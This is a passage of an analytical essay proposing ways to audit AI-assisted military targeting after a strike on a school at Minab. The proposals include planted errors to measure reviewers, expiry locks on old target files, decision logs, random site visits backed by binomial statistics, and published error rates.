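It also gives an estimate of how good the software is. In the invented example of a supplier who claimed 95%, reviewers approved 950 of 1,000 recommended targets and rejected 50, which seemed to confirm the claim. Now suppose trainers plant 40 false targets in a similar list and the same reviewers catch ten of them, or a quarter. If they catch real errors at the same rate, their 50 rejections imply

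50 ÷ 0.25 = 200 wrong targets

in the original thousand, so the software was right 80% of the time. Forty plants make for a rough estimate. The catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 41%, which puts the software's accuracy between about 60% and 88%. That is a wide range, but the claimed 95% is well outside it. The sum assumes that all 50 rejected targets really were wrong. Jumpy reviewers reject good targets too, and trainers can correct for this by counting how many known good ones they throw out.

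An exercise that included a few stale records would probably have revealed the misunderstanding at Central Command before the war with Iran. Trainers would have seen staff approve a ten-year-old file and asked why, and the staff would have said they expected Maven to warn them if a file was out of date.

Planting errors on a live target list is more dangerous than planting them in an exercise, because someone might attack a false target. A tag that blocked weapons release would reduce the danger, but few commanders would want to rely on it. In exercises, the main risk is that the planted errors are too easy to spot, particularly if the trainers work for the officer whose headquarters they are grading. Reviewers may also be more alert than usual because they expect planted errors. That is partly a benefit, since regular planting keeps errors common enough that reviewers keep looking for them.

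### Target files that expire

Buildings change use while their files stay the same. If 2% of the sites on a list change use each year (an invented rate, and probably too low for a city at war), the share of files that are wrong after ten years is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

and after 20 years it is 33%. The Decoder reports that American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and that at least two intelligence databases had never had a link to the official one.

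Under an expiry rule, each file carries the date on which somebody last compared the site with a fresh image. After a year, the software stops offering the target until an analyst attaches a new image and signs for it. With 10,000 fixed sites and 250 working days, analysts would need to check 40 files a day. At half an hour each, three analysts could do it. Even if that estimate is ten times too low, the job would need 30 people, which is not many for a force that struck more than 13,000 targets in six weeks.

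The United States had weaker versions of this rule before Minab. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story reprinted by Oman Observer, reports that intelligence officers are expected to check old Defense Intelligence Agency data against newer imagery. Yuan writes that both the old target database and its half-finished replacement also included a notice that the information on Iran had to be updated before use. Senior commanders went ahead anyway. Such a notice does not block the use of old data, because a hurried officer can dismiss it.

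A lock on expired target files needs an override, because an old target may become urgent overnight. But a named officer outside the command should control the override, and each use should count toward a total reported to Congress. A commander might override one expired file without much thought, but it would be harder to sign for 600 in an afternoon.

The lock also has to operate in peacetime, because wartime is too late. According to Yuan, Pentagon leaders kept pressing for more targets in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards, and analysts had time to update only the highest priorities, such as missile launchers and aircraft. That choice was defensible that week, but the problem had started long before. The Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, so nobody had much reason to reopen the file on a minor naval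 base until the president made the navy a main target. A lock based on dates would help here because it applies to every file regardless of priority.

Analysts can also renew a file without looking properly, and repeated reviews of the Minab building left its entry unchanged. The renewal form should therefore require an old and a new picture side by side. Someone outside the unit should redo a few renewals each month without seeing the first analyst's answer.

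### Logs of advice and review

A useful log would record what the software recommended, its score and version, the age of the data behind it, which images the reviewer opened, how long the review took and what the reviewer decided. Such logs would have shown whether Israeli officers typically spent seconds or hours reviewing a name from Lavender. They would also have shown whether algorithms had any part in choosing the target on the night Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi died in Iraq. Central Command has given two incompatible answers to that question.

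*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Logging AI's role in each strike would remove that obstacle with little effort, and the software probably records much of this already. In 1991, the Army apparently feared that data recorders would disrupt its Patriot batteries. That fear was reasonable for a weapon that has to fire within a minute, but it would be much less reasonable for planning software in a headquarters.

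Review time is a crude measure, however. An officer can leave a file open without reading it, and if a commander orders ten-minute reviews, officers can wait ten minutes before approving. The log is better for catching approvals that could not have followed a real review, such as 40 in 15 minutes, or one by someone who never opened an image. But logs can be lost, as the drone footage of the Razzo houses was by the time investigators wanted it. Sending a daily copy to an inspector outside the command would preserve the record even if the command lost its own.

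### Random visits to strike sites

After a campaign, or in any area where the fighting has stopped, investigators can draw a random sample of strikes from the full log and visit every sampled site, whether or not anyone has complained. At each site they would check whether the target matched its description in the file and whether civilians died. Because the sample is random, they can estimate rates of misidentification and civilian death. Complaints and famous cases cannot support such estimates, because complaints come mostly from places with telephones and surviving relatives, and famous cases come from wherever reporters happened to be.

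The coalition's records for Iraq implied that one airstrike in 157 had killed civilians, while Khan and Gopal's visits implied about one in five. Surprisingly few random visits would have been enough to choose between those rates. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* visits find no strike that killed civilians is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

which for 20 visits is (156/157)²⁰ ≈ 0.88 under the official rate and 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01 under the other. The other rows of the table come from the same binomial formula.

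| Strikes that killed civilians, among 20 visited | If the true rate is 1 in 157 | If the true rate is 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | about 1% |
| One | 11% | 6% |
| Two or more | 0.7% | 93% |
| Four or more | about 7 in a million | 59% |

Finding four strikes that killed civilians in a sample of 20 would have made the official rate untenable, and finding two would have cast serious doubt on it. The coalition could have done this check in a few weeks at any time after Nineveh became accessible, given that two journalists covered 103 sites.

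Supporting a good claim takes many more visits than refuting a bad one. Twenty visits without a single error sound reassuring, but they are compatible with an error rate of almost 14%. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, investigators need enough clean checks for 0.99ⁿ to fall below 0.05:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

so 299 checks with no errors at all. If they find one error they need 473 checks. The number hardly depends on the size of the campaign, so about 300 would serve for 5,000 strikes or for 50,000. An air force with a genuinely good record might also need more than 300. If one strike in 157 really does kill civilians, 299 random visits will find at least one such strike about 85% of the time.

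A sample can expose an overstated claim even if investigators can't reach every site. Lack of access is the usual objection, and it is a strong one while the enemy holds the ground. American investigators won't be able to visit Minab, for example. But suppose investigators draw 100 strikes, reach 60 of the sites and find that civilians died at six. If no civilians died at the other 40, the rate for the whole sample is 6%. If civilians died at all of them, it is 46%. Even the lower figure is more than nine times the official rate for Iraq. The missing sites would only stop the air force from claiming that its record was good, which seems fair when nobody has checked them. Investigators must report the sites they couldn't reach, however, and must not replace them with easier ones.

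The log can be incomplete. Coalition entries for Qaiyara left out a strike on the main bridge, although the coalition had posted video of it, so no sample drawn from the log could have included it. Investigators should therefore also choose some small areas at random, look for damage on satellite images and try to match each crater to a log entry. Khan and Gopal worked from the ground up in this way. Delay makes investigation harder because families move and builders clear the rubble. Witnesses may also be at risk from whoever now runs the town.

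### A damage assessment nobody can call off

Phase three of battle damage assessment almost always follows a noteworthy strike, sources told Cohen, but commanders could choose not to order it after Minab. A better rule would start the review automatically after any credible report of mass civilian deaths, and after a small random sample of other strikes. The command could ask to keep the review secret but not to cancel it. Analysts would also have to say whether the target matched its description in the file.

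An American official defended the decision to Cohen by saying that the review and the Pentagon's investigation could not run at the same time, because the investigation had to be independent of every agency with a role in the strike. Another of Cohen's sources said they could have. The source seems right about timing, since studying satellite images doesn't interfere with interviewing officers. But the official had a point about independence, because the Defense Intelligence Agency, which normally does phase three, had passed on the wrong label. A review of its own file should include analysts from outside the agency.

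Starting an assessment automatically doesn't protect the analysts who write its conclusions. They will have noticed that the agency's director lost his job after its 2025 findings on Iran's nuclear sites leaked, whether or not the leak was the reason. A fixed term for the director would help, as would requiring the agency to send the assessment to the congressional intelligence committees on the day it goes to the defense secretary.

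### Publishing the error rate

Most of these checks could improve targeting even if they were kept secret. Publishing the results would serve outsiders who rely on the claim, including allies, legislators and people living near a target. Twice a year, a command would publish how many strikes it made, how many used AI, how many of those it checked afterwards, and how many of the checked strikes had hit something other than what the target file described.

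The number of cases a command has checked matters more than the number of errors it reports, because a command that checks nothing will have no errors to report. The number of strikes also matters. If 5% of targets are wrong at 50 strikes a day, two or three wrong places are hit each day. If software cuts the error rate to 1% but raises the pace to 1,000 strikes a day, ten are hit. Dorsey and Moffett argue that a debate confined to technical fixes leaves the expansion of what armies attack unchallenged. This arithmetic partly supports them, since a command could honestly publish a falling error rate while hitting four times as many wrong buildings. None of these checks can establish whether a war, or a class of targets, is lawful.

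Armies will say that published error rates help the enemy, and a breakdown by weather and terrain could, because an opponent who learned that the software fails in snow would wait for snow. Users and inspectors could reasonably get the full breakdown immediately, while the public gets only totals six months later, which would reveal very little. Secrecy inside the military is harder to defend. Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon and Central Command had begun using powers meant for highly sensitive information to restrict basic planning details that the services used to share, so even people who could act on an error rate might not see it.

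A published rate should also have consequences. Hudson borrows the idea of an error budget from software engineering, where a service that exceeds an agreed level of failure gets no new releases until engineers understand the problem. He also cites the Red Cross, which recommends re-testing or suspending military AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability. For targeting, the supplier's own accuracy claim could set the budget. If the supplier claims 95% and random checks find six wrong targets in 50, the software would stop nominating that type of target until somebody finds out why. Commanders may pressure the checkers, however, because a bad result would take a tool away from them.

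### The cost in speed

David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days. He also recalled that restrictive rules had led American forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people had died as a result. Anyone proposing another check has to account for the deaths that delay can cause.

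But Deptula blamed the 45 days on a demand for complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed, which none of these checks requires. Ground visits, phase three reviews and publication happen after a strike, and file renewal happens before the war, so none of them causes delay. Only blind judging and the lock on expired files delay a strike, and an army could exempt moving targets from both.

Deptula expects a war with China to involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. At 10,000 a day, spending ten minutes blind-judging each target would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. Judging a random tenth of them would take 21 people. The sample would miss most of the individual mistakes, but it would still give an unbiased estimate of the error rate within a day. Deptula also argues, reasonably, that tools for protecting civilians don't apply to an invasion fleet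 crossing to Taiwan. They would apply to his other example, cutting communications on the Chinese mainland, which would presumably mean hitting fixed sites using files that may be years old.

### Software that looks for stale files

The Minab school was on Google Maps. Some targeting experts want software to compare files automatically with such public services and flag mismatches for a person to examine, The Decoder reports. Software might take an hour to do work on old files that takes people three weeks. *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, an opinion piece benvanroo wrote two weeks after the strike, complains that everyone asked whether AI had caused it and nobody asked whether AI might prevent the next one. It argues that refusing to measure this also causes civilian casualties, which is a good argument and one that the arithmetic of rare errors supports.

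Take 10,000 target files, of which 200 are out of date. A checker finds 90% of the stale ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

200 × 0.90 = 180 stale files flagged

9,800 × 0.05 = 490 good files flagged

Only 27% of the flags are correct. That error rate would be disastrous in an AI program that chose people to kill, but it is tolerable in one that raises doubts about targets, because a false alarm takes up perhaps 20 minutes of an analyst's time with a photograph. Checking all 670 flags would take about 223 hours.

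Palantir demonstrated tools of this kind in June 2025, eight months before Minab. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes one, Collateral Concern Check, which searches within a chosen distance of a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. The search always includes the military's list of protected places, which can be out of date. The customer chooses any other data, the search distance and the number of checks. A second application, Target Workbench, can scan reports, photographs and social media for signs of civilians, which the user then confirms or rejects. It is not publicly known whether Central Command ran such a check on the school. If it did, and searched only a protected list that lacked the school, the check would have found nothing and made a wrong label look safer.

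By November, Palantir was promoting itself on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The only public evidence for the features it added after the strike is still that they have caught some anomalies. In the example above, a checker that found 30% of the stale files instead of 90% would also have caught some, but it would have found 60 and missed 140.

The new features need the same tests as the old ones. Independent testers could plant files for sites they know have changed use and count how many the software flags. They could also run it on the sites in Iraq and Syria that journalists have already investigated, where the answers are known. Both the software and the testers would have to use only data from before each strike. A language model trained on later news would be unsuitable because it might identify the Razzo houses from the magazine article. These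 tests would put nobody in danger and could begin immediately.

The checker also has to use different sources from the system it is checking. If both rely on the official database, the checker will repeat the database's errors. Public maps can be abused too, since an army that learns about the check may falsely list its barracks as a kindergarten. The attacker would then lose an analyst's time and might miss a legitimate strike. This is also a reason to have a person check a recent photograph at the end of the process, and to keep measuring how often that person is right.
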